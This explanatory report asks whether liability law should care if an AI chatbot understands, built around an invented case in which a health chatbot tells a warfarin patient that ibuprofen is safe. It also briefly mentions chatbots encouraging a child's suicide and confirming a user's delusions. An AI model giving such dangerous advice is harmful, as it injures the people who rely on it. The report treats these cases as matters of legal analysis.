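# Whether liability law should care if an AI system really understands

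## What "understanding" means and how liability works

Civil liability law lets people who have been harmed recover money from whoever is legally responsible. Courts have long applied it to careless doctors and faulty machines. They now face claims about AI chatbots, which answer questions in fluent sentences and sometimes give advice that injures people. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether judges in these cases should care if the chatbot understood what it said.

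The blood-thinner example is an invented case. A woman on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, tells a health chatbot that she takes it and asks whether she can take ibuprofen. The chatbot answers that ibuprofen is safe for her. She takes it and has a serious bleed.

The answer was wrong by official standards. Britain's NHS, in *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, tells patients on warfarin not to take ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed. In the United States, the FDA's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label* lists taking blood-thinning drugs as raising the risk of stomach bleeding. *Does coprescribing nonsteroidal anti‐inflammatory drugs and oral anticoagulants increase the risk*, a study of British health records, compared 3,177 patients on blood thinners alone with 3,177 similar patients who were also prescribed an ibuprofen-type drug. The patients with the extra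 prescription had major bleeding at 2.77 times the rate of those on blood thinners alone.

After the bleed, the woman's lawyer puts the same facts to the chatbot in a multiple-choice exam question. It picks the right option and correctly explains why the two drugs together cause bleeding. Did it understand the interaction?

The case is invented, but researchers have measured gaps much like this one. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) generated conversations around 32,155 recommendations from medical guidelines. They tested whether models could recognise each recommendation in a conversation and whether they followed it in their own replies. OpenAI's GPT-5 recognised 79% and followed 63%. DeepSeek-R1 recognised the most, about 90%, but followed only half. In British general practice, *A Real-World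 Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) found that an AI reviewer caught every case with a medication problem but produced a fully correct output in fewer than half of cases. Its errors in applying facts to a patient's context outnumbered its errors of fact by six to one.

Human users widen the gap. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to work through, either with a chatbot or with whatever they would normally use at home. When given the whole scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, worse than people without a chatbot. Users often left out symptoms, so the models were not always to blame. But two users who described a bleed around the brain in very similar words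 got opposite advice, one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well fail less often. *MedPI* (2026), which used simulated patients, already found GPT-5 ahead of most rivals on core medical competence, but still well short of what safe use would need. But a court has to consider the version the woman used.

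An exam is decent evidence of a person's understanding because people who can define a concept can usually also use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether the same is true of language models. Its "potemkin rate" is the share of questions about a concept that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. The rate was high for all seven models tested. A correct answer to the lawyer's exam question is therefore weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a model than when it comes from a pharmacist.

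### Three senses of the word

Someone who says that the chatbot understood might mean only that it reliably gives right answers to the questions people actually ask, however they phrase them. Reliability is a matter of degree and can be stated as a percentage. In this sense, the chatbot understood the drug interaction when the question was written like an exam question, but not when a patient asked.

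In a more demanding sense, a system understands if it has internal representations, meaning states that stand for things like warfarin or bleeding risk, and uses them to get answers right in situations unlike those in its training. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) defend a version of this view in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. In their version, a model can represent concepts, then facts that connect concepts, then principles that unify many facts.

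Their best example comes from Othello, a board game in which a move flips the opponent's discs. Researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. It learned to produce legal moves, even in parts of the game that the researchers had kept out of its training. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity, and the probes were almost always right. The model might not have been using this information to choose moves, so the researchers also altered its internal record of a disc. The model then produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

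The medical evidence is thinner. In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models*, Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked small models which of two compounds belonged to a given drug class, then changed the class so that the other compound became correct. When they copied internal activity from the original run into the changed one, the model's preference moved back towards its original answer, by about three quarters of the distance at the most influential positions near the class name. But copying a model's early activity at the words that name a drug class is close to swapping the words, so the experiment shows that the model uses the class name, not how much it represents about what such drugs do. The experiment also did not test interactions between drugs.

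Beckmann and Queloz point out that these models contain both sophisticated mechanisms and shallow shortcuts, and that one model may use either, depending on the task. This may explain the exam puzzle. Perhaps the exam wording engaged a representation of the drug interaction, while the woman's chattier question engaged a shortcut. Nobody could know that without examining the particular model.

The remaining sense of "understanding" is a conscious grasp of meaning. A pharmacist has it when she knows what a bleed is and what it would be like to have one.

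In this report, *functional understanding* means using information correctly across varied and new situations, regardless of what, if anything, the system experiences. A system's performance is evidence of functional understanding, and its internal representations may explain it. *Genuine understanding* means grasping what words mean, as opposed to just producing the right words. Philosophers disagree about what genuine understanding requires and whether a machine can have it.

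### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that a program alone cannot produce understanding is a thought experiment in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room, able to read English but not Chinese. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, along with English rules for matching the symbols by shape and handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, they call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers. With good enough rules and enough practice, his answers read like a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories in the normal way. To the people outside, his answers in the two languages are equally good, but he understands only the English.

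The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarizes the reasoning as follows. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that ran it would understand Chinese. Searle could run it without understanding Chinese, so running the program is not enough. Searle thought that machines can think, since brains are machines. He denied only that a machine could think just by running the right program, which is a narrower claim than many people remember.

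The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only a part, and the whole system of man, rule book and scratch paper understands. Searle answers that if he memorised everything and left the room, he would be the whole system and still would not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Ned Block and David Cole replied that he might then have two minds, with the English speaker unaware of the Chinese one. The more general virtual mind reply is that a running program might create a mind distinct from both the man and the room. Although it does not show that such a mind exists, this looks like the most damaging objection, because it is consistent with everything Searle says about himself and challenges only his inference from "he does not understand" to "nothing here understands".

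Other critics propose a different machine. In the robot reply, they argue that symbols get their meaning from causal contact with the world, so a computer with cameras and limbs could understand even though a sealed room could not. Searle answers that the camera signals would only give the man more symbols he doesn't understand. In the brain simulator reply, the program copies every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines the man reproducing those firings by working valves in a system of water pipes, and says that neither the man nor the pipes understand. This answer relies on an intuition about the pipes, and according to the intuition reply, such intuitions are poor evidence about systems as large and fast as a brain.

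The other minds reply is the closest to what happens in a courtroom. It holds that we credit other people with understanding because of how they behave, so we should do so for a machine that behaves the same way. Searle responds that the dispute is about what we attribute to people when we say they understand, and that how we know that they understand is a separate question. That may be fair as philosophy, but a judge who has to make a finding about understanding needs some way of knowing.

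For liability, the design of Searle's thought experiment matters more than who wins the debate about it. Because Searle sets it up so that the answers are equally good with or without understanding, a lack of genuine understanding cannot by itself explain the woman's bleed. A Chinese room with a better rule book would have warned her, and a pharmacist with full understanding might still have made a mistake.

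### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett, a long-standing critic of the Chinese room, argued that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer reliably predicts what it does, and that there is no further hidden fact to find. He called this way of predicting behavior the intentional stance. For example, one could in principle predict a chess program's moves from its circuits, but it is far quicker to suppose that the program wants to win, knows the rules and will choose sensible moves.

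Dennett's intentional stance gives a mixed result for the chatbot. If we assume it believes that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, we correctly predict its exam answer but not what it says in conversation, and if we assume it doesn't know this, the reverse happens. A follower of Dennett can say that the chatbot has the belief in some contexts but not others, like a student who passes pharmacology and then gives a relative the wrong tablets.

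Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, think lawyers will adopt the intentional stance towards AI whatever philosophers decide, because describing such systems without mentioning goals often hides more than it reveals. They say Searle's distinction between original and borrowed meaning "does little work in legal analysis", since courts already attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds.

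Of the three senses, reliable performance is the easiest to test in court. If the developer has kept the right version, an expert can put the woman's question to it hundreds of times in varied wording and report how often the answer is dangerous. Testing for internal representations requires a specialist with access to the model's inner workings, and Beckmann and Queloz concede that the field has little consensus on its methods. Conscious grasp has no accepted test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that "real" understanding would become undetectable once machines use language as well as people do in every context.

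### What a claimant has to prove

In a civil case, the claimant (the plaintiff, in American courts) says she suffered a wrong, and the defendant is the party she sues. If she wins, she usually gets damages, a sum meant to put her, as far as money can, in the position she would have been in without the wrong.

In an ordinary negligence claim, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused an injury for which the law gives compensation. The standard of proof is normally "more likely than not".

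The bleeding figures illustrate that standard. If adding ibuprofen multiplies the rate of major bleeds by 2.77, then roughly 100 of every 277 bleeds among people taking both drugs would have happened without it. The other 177, or 64%, would not have, which makes the ibuprofen the more likely cause. But the study's margin of error includes a multiplier as low as 1.84, which gives 46%, too low to meet the standard. The calculation also assumes that the drugs, rather than some other difference between the patients, caused the extra bleeds. Some American courts have reasoned from doubled risks in this way, but the woman's lawyers would also want evidence from her own medical history. They would also have to show that she would not have taken the ibuprofen if the chatbot had warned her.

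A defendant has to be a legal person, which means a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that can own property and be sued. AI systems are not legal persons, so the woman cannot sue the chatbot. She can sue the developer, the company that trained the model, or the deployer, the company that offered it to patients. Gervais and Nay point out that the law of several American states allows an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. Even then, a claimant would sue the company, because the company is the legal person.

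She could frame her claim in several ways. One is **negligence**, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The court applies an objective standard, comparing the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant actually thought. She would look for evidence that the companies failed to run tests or ignored warnings.

**Strict product liability** does not require a claimant to prove carelessness. She must show that the defendant supplied a product, that it was defective and that the defect harmed her. Under a common American test, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Courts traditionally blocked such claims over software by treating it as information or a service, but according to Gervais and Nay, recent chatbot cases are moving away from that position.

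**Intentional torts** are civil wrongs, such as battery and deceit, for which the claimant must prove the defendant's state of mind (the mental element). To prove intent, it is generally enough to show that the defendant either wanted the harm or knew with substantial certainty that it would follow. For deceit, the defendant must have known that a statement was false, or not cared whether it was true. When the defendant is a company, courts treat what its employees did or knew as the company's own, which is called attribution.

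**Professional duties** apply to people such as doctors and lawyers once they take on a patient or client. The law then expects the care and skill of a competent member of the profession, and this expected level is called the standard of care. Most claims that a professional breached these duties are negligence claims with a higher standard.

| Claim | What the claimant must show | Mental element? | Whose mind? |
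|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty, lack of reasonable care, causation, harm | No | Nobody's: the court judges the conduct of the developer or deployer |
| Strict product liability | A product, a defect, causation, harm | No | Nobody's: the court judges the product |
| Intentional torts | A wrongful act done with intent or knowledge and, for most of them, resulting harm | Yes | The human defendant's, or that of people whose knowledge counts as the company's |
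| Professional duties | A professional relationship, care below the profession's standard, causation, harm | Usually not | Nobody's: the court judges the professional's conduct |

### Two ways to frame the rule

The table includes nothing about the chatbot's own mind, if it has one. That fits the view that liability depends on behaviour. On this view, the court considers what the system did and how carefully people built, tested and sold it, but not whether it understands. Gervais and Nay defend a similar position.

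On the rival framing, some legal result depends on whether the system understood, and such a rule could help either side. A developer might argue that a program that understands nothing cannot know of a danger or deceive anyone. The woman might cite the exam answer to argue that the chatbot had the fact, so the company had it too. Or she might accept the developer's premise and argue that the company was wrong to sell health advice from a system that understands nothing.

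How much the framings differ depends on which sense of "understanding" the rule uses. Under a rule about functional understanding, the court would again look at the system's behaviour, perhaps with some evidence about its internal workings, so the practical difference would be small. Under a rule about genuine understanding, people injured by two chatbots could have different rights even if the chatbots had identical records of answers and were sold with identical care.

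## Negligence: judging the conduct of the people behind the system

Courts decided long ago that a negligence case does not depend on how well the defendant thinks. The leading authority is the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Menlove built a hay rick near the edge of his land, close to two cottages owned by the claimant. Badly stacked hay can heat up and catch fire by itself, and for five weeks people warned Menlove that his might. He had insured his stock, and when someone advised him to take the rick down, he said "he would chance it". He did cut a kind of chimney through the hay, but this may have made things worse. The rick caught fire, and the flames spread to his barn and stables and then destroyed the cottages.

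The trial judge told the jury to measure Menlove's conduct against the caution of a prudent man. His lawyers argued that the jury should instead ask whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement. If he had, he should not have to pay for the misfortune of lacking "the highest order of intelligence". Chief Justice Tindal rejected this argument, saying that judgement varies from person to person as much as the length of their feet, so a standard tied to each defendant's own judgement would be no rule at all.

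The court therefore never had to decide whether Menlove was foolish or had knowingly taken a risk. One of the judges suspected that he was thinking of his insurance. Under the rule his lawyers wanted, the case would have depended on what he was thinking, which only he knew.

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, gave the objective standard its best-known defence in *The Common Law* (1881). One practical reason he gave was that nobody can accurately measure another person's powers and limitations. His main reason was that people who live together need everyone to reach a certain average of conduct. A man who is born hasty and awkward may be forgiven in heaven, but his accidents hurt his neighbours as much as deliberate carelessness would, so they can fairly require him to meet their standard or pay. Holmes also accepted the converse, that someone with a wicked heart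 has broken no rule if his outward conduct is what the law requires.

Both reasons apply to a dispute about a chatbot. Conscious understanding is even harder to measure in a machine than in Menlove, and the woman's bleed is just as serious whatever happened inside the system.

The objective standard has exceptions. Holmes himself allowed for obvious incapacities. The law does not require a blind man to see, for example, but he must take his blindness into account when he decides what to do. Courts compare a child with a reasonable child of similar age and experience, though American courts usually drop this allowance when the child does something dangerous that is normally for adults, such as driving. Courts also take superior knowledge into account, so a driver who happens to know that a bridge is icy has to drive like a reasonable person who knows it.

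The allowance for children protects a child who is sued. An adult who leaves a child in charge of a pharmacy counter can't rely on it, and neither could a company that argued nobody should expect too much of a system with a limited grasp of medicine. The rule about superior knowledge could matter a good deal to the woman, because if the company's testers had seen the chatbot reassure warfarin patients, the court would ask what a reasonable company would have done with those results.

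### Whose conduct counts

Air Canada made the best-known attempt to shift responsibility onto a chatbot, in a dispute over a refund. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could still claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt also phoned the airline and learned that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee mentioned claiming it after travel. Relying on the chatbot, Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for the refund within the week. Air Canada refused. An employee eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had linked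 to the correct page.

Moffatt, who had no lawyer, brought a small claim against Air Canada in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The adjudicator, Christopher Rivers, treated it as a claim for negligent misrepresentation (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). That requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. The duty was easy to find because Air Canada was selling Moffatt a service.

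Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". Press coverage later attributed the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it was Rivers's description of the airline's argument. He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or the chatbot.

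Rivers found, on very little evidence, that the airline had not taken reasonable care. The airline had told him nothing about what kind of system the chatbot was. He faulted the airline because its website contradicted itself and it could not say why a customer should trust one part over another. He ordered it to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

Business Law Today points out that this decision came from a tribunal, not a court, so it carries little weight as precedent. Its reasoning is ordinary, though, and would also apply to the company that offered the woman the health chatbot. Nobody in the case asked whether the chatbot understood the bereavement policy, and it is hard to see how the answer could have helped either side.

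California has since addressed the airline's argument by statute. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, better known as AB 316 and in force since January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that it did so autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems more accurate. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), cited Air Canada as a defendant that had tried the argument, but the committee knew of none that had won with it.

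The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that judges might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Legislature's *AB 316* describes Senate amendments of September 2025 that clarified what defendants could still argue. The final text lets them present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. Claimants still have to prove every part of their case.

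So a company can no longer argue that the chatbot acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the answer. Defendants who would have used the first argument will presumably try the second, and judges will have to decide when the two are really the same. The statute does prevent the company from escaping liability by showing that the chatbot understood the woman's question and decided for itself what to tell her.

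AB 316 removes a defense, but it does not make anyone liable. A bolder approach is to treat the chatbot as an employee. Under **vicarious liability**, an employer has to pay if its delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, even if it chose, trained and supervised the driver well. The claimant must show that the driver committed a tort, was an employee, and was acting in the course of employment. Courts can interpret the last condition broadly. In a 1968 American case, a drunk Coast Guard seaman turned some wheels on a drydock wall for no apparent reason, and his ship fell against the dock and damaged it. The government had to pay because the court regarded damage by drunken sailors crossing the dock as a risk of running ships.

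Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, extends the idea to machines that learn. He worries that negligence law leaves a gap when a machine's behaviour was unforeseeable, because there may be no careless human to hold liable and the victim gets nothing. Yet if a person doing the same job had made the same mistake, the company would have had to pay. Huberman thinks a company shouldn't escape liability by replacing its staff with machines.

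Under his proposal, the court first compares the machine's outward behaviour with what a reasonable person would have done. A self-driving car that misses a stop sign and hits a pedestrian has acted negligently if a reasonable driver would have seen the sign and avoided the collision. The court then asks whether the harm came from the kind of risk that the machine's job created. If so, the deployer pays. The court does not examine the algorithm. Since nobody can sue the machine itself, the victim has one defendant instead of two.

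Huberman borrows Dennett's intentional stance, but only as a legal fiction. He treats the machine as an actor to settle who owes what to whom, and takes no position on whether machines have beliefs or intentions. He was writing about physical machines such as cars and surgical robots, but his reasoning applies fairly easily to the woman's case. A reasonable person advising patients about medicines would not have told her that ibuprofen was safe. On that basis the deployer would pay, however carefully it had tested the chatbot.

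The strongest criticism comes from Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), who uses a similar example. A user asks a model whether a type of mushroom is edible, the model says yes, and the user is poisoned. If the model made the answer up, it looks negligent, like a professional who invents facts for a client. But if it took the answer from a database supplied by its developer, the court would have to ask whether the model knew or should have known that the database was unreliable, and whether it was reasonable to trust the developer. Ramakrishnan thinks it absurd that the developer's liability should depend on the answers. A developer that carelessly supplied the database should presumptively be liable, however reasonable the model was.

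Huberman could reply that he looks only at outward behaviour. But a human pharmacist who relies on a standard reference book with a misprint has not been negligent, so comparing the model with a reasonable person means considering what information it had. The rule would therefore bring back some of the questions about the machine's mind that it was supposed to avoid.

### The company's care or the chatbot's answer

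Ramakrishnan's article is a qualified defence of using ordinary negligence law to judge the people who develop foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. A developer's duty to take reasonable care covers everything it does, including choosing data, training, testing, monitoring and deciding who gets access, and a court can look at all of these together. For example, if a company relies on software to flag suspicious conversations and on staff to review them, how much review is reasonable depends on how good the software is. A design defect claim would tend to look at the software alone. Negligence also lets a court count the benefits that a model brings to people other than its users.

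Ramakrishnan admits that negligence law leaves some harms uncovered. Courts generally recognise no duty to avoid causing purely financial loss or emotional distress, except in special circumstances. Moffatt was Air Canada's customer, but a stranger cheated by a sales bot might have no claim against a developer who had failed to test it. Ramakrishnan would cover such cases with a new duty to take care not to release systems whose behaviour would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did the same. The woman doesn't need this new duty, because she suffered a physical injury. In the United States, however, a chatbot company could try to defeat her claim by relying on a 1991 case in which a federal appeals court refused, partly on free-speech grounds, to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia liable for its dangerous errors.

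The main alternative is to judge what the machine did. Ryan Abbott, the law professor who proposed the "reasonable computer", illustrates it with three crane accidents, which Huberman summarises. In the first, a human operator misjudges where to drop a steel frame, and it lands on a passer-by. In the second, the operator does everything right, but the crane is defective and tips over. In the third, a computer operating the crane makes the same mistake as the human in the first. Current law treats the third accident, like the second, as a case about a defective product. Abbott thinks it belongs with the first, because the computer was doing a worker's job and made a mistake that a worker could make. He argues that the manufacturer's liability should depend on whether the computer's act fell below a reasonable standard. He adds that once machines are safer than people and practical to use in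 their place, they should set the standard for people too.

A court can apply such a standard in two ways, which can give opposite results. Suppose the health chatbot answers 1,000,000 questions a year. In 100 answers it wrongly tells someone that a dangerous combination of drugs is safe, and 10 serious bleeds follow. If the court looks only at the answer the woman got, she wins, because no reasonable pharmacist would have given it. If the court looks at the chatbot's overall record, it sees one dangerous answer in 10,000. If pharmacists make such mistakes more often than that, the chatbot meets the standard and she loses.

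Even the error rate depends on what one counts. Suppose that only 2,000 of the million questions came from people on blood thinners who were asking about painkillers, and that all 100 bad answers were among them. Then the chatbot's error rate on the questions that mattered was one in 20. Ramakrishnan calls this kind of difficulty the baseline problem, and he thinks it gets worse as models become more general. If a home assistant that runs every appliance in a house burns the house down, there may be no human job to compare it with. Comparing a model with other models requires choosing which ones. And if nearly all doctors come to rely on one diagnostic model, its error rate will match the profession's almost by definition, so it could never count as negligent.

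Foreseeability matters most when a court judges the company's care. The claimant usually has to show only that the defendant could foresee harm of that general kind, not exactly how the harm came about. Drug labels already warn about bleeding, and a company that offers health advice can foresee that some of its users will be taking warfarin. Huberman's worry about unpredictable machines is therefore weak here, though it is serious where a system does something nobody had thought of. When a court judges the answer instead, it asks whether a reasonable adviser would have seen the danger, regardless of what the company could foresee.

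The woman would find it harder to prove breach if the court judges the company's care. The company holds the test results and the records of earlier complaints, and she would need lawyers and experts to obtain and interpret them. Ramakrishnan expects that victims of egregious behaviour would find enough evidence to reach a jury, but he worries that the cost would lower their settlements or stop them from suing. He proposes letting a jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone when the model has clearly malfunctioned. Courts already allow similar inferences for some accidents that rarely happen without carelessness, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window. The company could still respond with evidence of its testing. Under a stronger version of the rule, it would have to prove that it had been careful.

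The warfarin answer could count as a malfunction, although a mistake about a drug interaction is less shocking than Ramakrishnan's central examples, a chatbot that encourages a child's suicide and one that confirms a psychotic user's delusions. He suggests that a malfunction could include behaviour that breaks clear expectations of safety or goes against what the developer intended. An answer that contradicts the drug's official label probably does both.

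| What the court judges | Does the company's foresight matter? | Main evidence of breach | Likely result for the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's care | Yes, but this kind of harm was foreseeable | Test results, complaints, safeguards considered; perhaps the answer itself, under Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule | Depends on what the company did |
| The single answer, against a reasonable human | No | The conversation and an expert pharmacist | She probably wins |
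| The overall error rate, against humans or other machines | No | The company's logs and an agreed comparison group | Depends on the comparison group |

In a negligence claim, it is better to judge the company's care. The single-answer test makes a company pay for some mistakes that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. That may be good policy, but it is effectively strict liability. The overall error rate is useful evidence but a poor test on its own, because a company can have a better record than human pharmacists and still have ignored a cheap fix.

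### What a safeguard is worth

American lawyers have a formula for deciding whether a company should have adopted a fix. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. When a precaution would only reduce the risk, the right comparison is between its burden and the loss it would prevent.

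If each serious bleed costs $500,000, counting medical care, lost earnings and suffering, the chatbot's 10 bleeds cost $5 million a year. Suppose the company could halve the number of bleeds by spending $2 million a year on a safeguard, perhaps a separate program that checks every answer about medicines against a database of interactions.

- Loss without the safeguard: 10 × $500,000 = $5 million
- Loss with the safeguard: 5 × $500,000 = $2.5 million
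- Loss prevented: $2.5 million, for a cost of $2 million

The safeguard is worth $500,000 a year more than it costs, so leaving it out was negligent. At $2 million, it has to prevent at least four bleeds a year to pay for itself. It might also frighten some people off medicines that were safe for them. If that did more than $500,000 of harm a year, leaving the safeguard out would not have been negligent. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, since judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. But the formula shows which facts the two sides would argue about.

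The woman would need more than a finding of negligence to win. The safeguard would have prevented half of the bleeds, so on these figures alone the chance that it would have prevented hers is exactly 50%, just short of the standard of proof. She needs evidence about her own conversation, and the obvious test is to put her question to the chatbot with the safeguard on and see whether it warns her.

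The other five bleeds are a harder problem for negligence law. Suppose the company had installed the safeguard, and a second one, also costing $2 million, would halve the remaining bleeds. The second safeguard would prevent only $1.25 million of loss, so the company could reasonably decline to buy it. Five people a year would still bleed after bad advice, and they could not recover damages for negligence because the company had been careful.

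Whether the chatbot has genuine understanding makes no difference to any of these figures. Functional understanding does affect them, because a system with more of it will make fewer mistakes. It also affects what counts as careful testing. A company that tested its chatbot only on exam questions, and never in the words that patients use, would have trouble calling that reasonable. Holmes expected courts, with experience, to turn the vague standard of the prudent man into rules requiring specific precautions, as they did with the rule about which side of the road to drive on. A requirement to test health chatbots on realistic conversations is a good candidate for such a rule.

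### Is it wrong to delegate care to a machine?

So far, a system's lack of understanding has mattered only because of the mistakes it may cause. In *Just Strict Liability*, Tilley (2022) makes the best moral argument that it matters in itself. She argues that tort law exists to get members of a community to take care of one another while they pursue their own ends. People do this by noticing others, using their knowledge of social life to predict what those others will probably do, and adjusting in time to avoid hurting them. Someone who hands this work over to a system that cannot do it has given up the ability to care for the people affected. Tilley considers this wrong even when the system is efficient and safe, because it treats those people "as unworthy of authentic human care".

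Tilley uses this to explain strict liability, which has long puzzled people who think tort law is about righting wrongs, because it makes someone who blasts rock with dynamite pay for the damage even when he took every reasonable precaution. The usual explanation is that blasting is extraordinarily dangerous. Tilley's is that once he has lit the fuse, the dynamite can't notice that someone is in the way. She puts algorithms in the same category. In her view, ordinary negligence is the right rule if a machine assists a person who stays in control, as with a car that helps its driver. If the machine replaces the person, as in a driverless car, whoever replaced the person should pay for the resulting injuries, even if they were careful.

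On this view, the woman's claim would depend on whether a human was still involved. If a pharmacist used the chatbot to draft a reply and then checked it, the woman would have to prove negligence. If the chatbot answered alone, the company would owe damages to her and to the other five, whatever safeguards it had. The theory also accounts for a sense of being wronged that the Hand formula leaves out. Many people would feel wronged to learn that nobody had been paying attention when they asked a question that their health depended on, even if the system rarely made errors.

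One reply is that the law has never required authentic care. A pharmacist who despises her customers and is distracted while she gives a correct warning has committed no tort. Tilley can answer that the pharmacist could still notice that something was wrong, whereas the company gave up that ability by using a chatbot. But a chatbot, unlike dynamite, can ask what other medicines a customer takes and change its advice when she mentions warfarin. If noticing and adjusting are what matter, a good enough chatbot does both, and the case for strict liability weakens as chatbots improve. If human attention is required, the chatbot's performance is irrelevant, and Tilley has to explain why someone who received a correct warning from a machine has been wronged.

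Huberman's article, published a year before Tilley's, contains another reply. He holds that causing harm without acting wrongfully is not a tort, and that using a machine that makes an activity safer should not count as abnormally dangerous. Tilley would answer that she has identified the wrongful act and that its wrongfulness does not depend on the level of risk. That answer is consistent, but it means that a company could become a wrongdoer by replacing inattentive staff with a better machine that reduced the number of bleeds.

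Ramakrishnan objects that liability harms other people when it discourages tools they would have found useful, and he argues that even someone who thinks about tort law only in terms of rights should count this against it. For many people who ask a chatbot about ibuprofen late at night, the alternative is no advice. Some of them also know they are talking to a machine and prefer it. It is hard to say that the company has treated those users as unworthy of human care. Tilley's argument is much stronger for people who never had a choice, such as a pedestrian in front of a driverless car, or a patient whose clinic replaced its advice line with a chatbot without telling her.

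One could also think the company should pay for the remaining five bleeds without accepting Tilley's reasoning. Holmes, discussing reservoirs and straying cattle, suggested that the safest way to ensure care may be to put the risk on whoever decides what precautions to take. The company makes that decision for its chatbot, and would still make it if the chatbot understood every word.

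## Product liability: judging the system itself

Manufacturers already have to pay for some injuries even if they took all reasonable care to prevent them. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued for this rule in 1944, in a case about a Coca-Cola bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand, and his court adopted it in 1963. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, an essay on product law and social media, summarises the reasons. Mass production had put a chain of wholesalers between maker and buyer. Buyers could not judge the goods, usually had no contract with the maker, and could rarely show which step in a complicated production process had gone wrong. The maker could anticipate dangers and insure against the injuries it failed to prevent.

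Most of this also describes a company that offers one chatbot to millions of patients. If the rule applies, the woman's case depends on whether the chatbot was defective.

### What makes a product defective

A product has a manufacturing defect if it came out different from what its maker intended, like a bottle with a hairline crack. A court would probably treat the warfarin answer as a result of the design, even though the company surely never intended it, because every customer uses the same software and nothing was wrong with the woman's copy.

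American courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the **consumer-expectations test**, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, rely on this test in their suit against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The woman could rely on it too, because people who ask a health chatbot about two common drugs don't expect it to approve a combination that can make them bleed.

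The company would reply that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes. Oddly, under this test a product can become less defective in law as its reputation gets worse. California judges also apply the test only to products that ordinary people know well enough to have definite expectations about, and a court might decide that health chatbots are too new.

Under the **risk-utility test**, the court weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. In many states, the claimant must point to a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. The test is easier for claimants in California, where once the woman shows that the design caused her injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

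The weighing is close to the Hand formula, so a drug-interaction checker that was worth its cost in a negligence claim would usually also count as a reasonable alternative design. The chatbot's exam answer suggests another design. If the model identifies the interaction when the question looks like an exam question, perhaps the company could have had the software rewrite every patient's question that way before answering. An expert could build this version and test it on the woman's question. If it gave the warning in nearly every test, her lawyers would have found a safer design through the exam answer, and nobody would have had to decide whether the chatbot "knew" about the interaction.

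In a strict liability claim over the system's design, the result for the five people a year who would still bleed after the company installed its first safeguard may depend on which test their state uses. They would lose under the risk-utility test, as they would in negligence, because the second safeguard was not worth its cost. But they could win under the consumer-expectations test, because a patient doesn't expect dangerous advice, however expensive it was to prevent.

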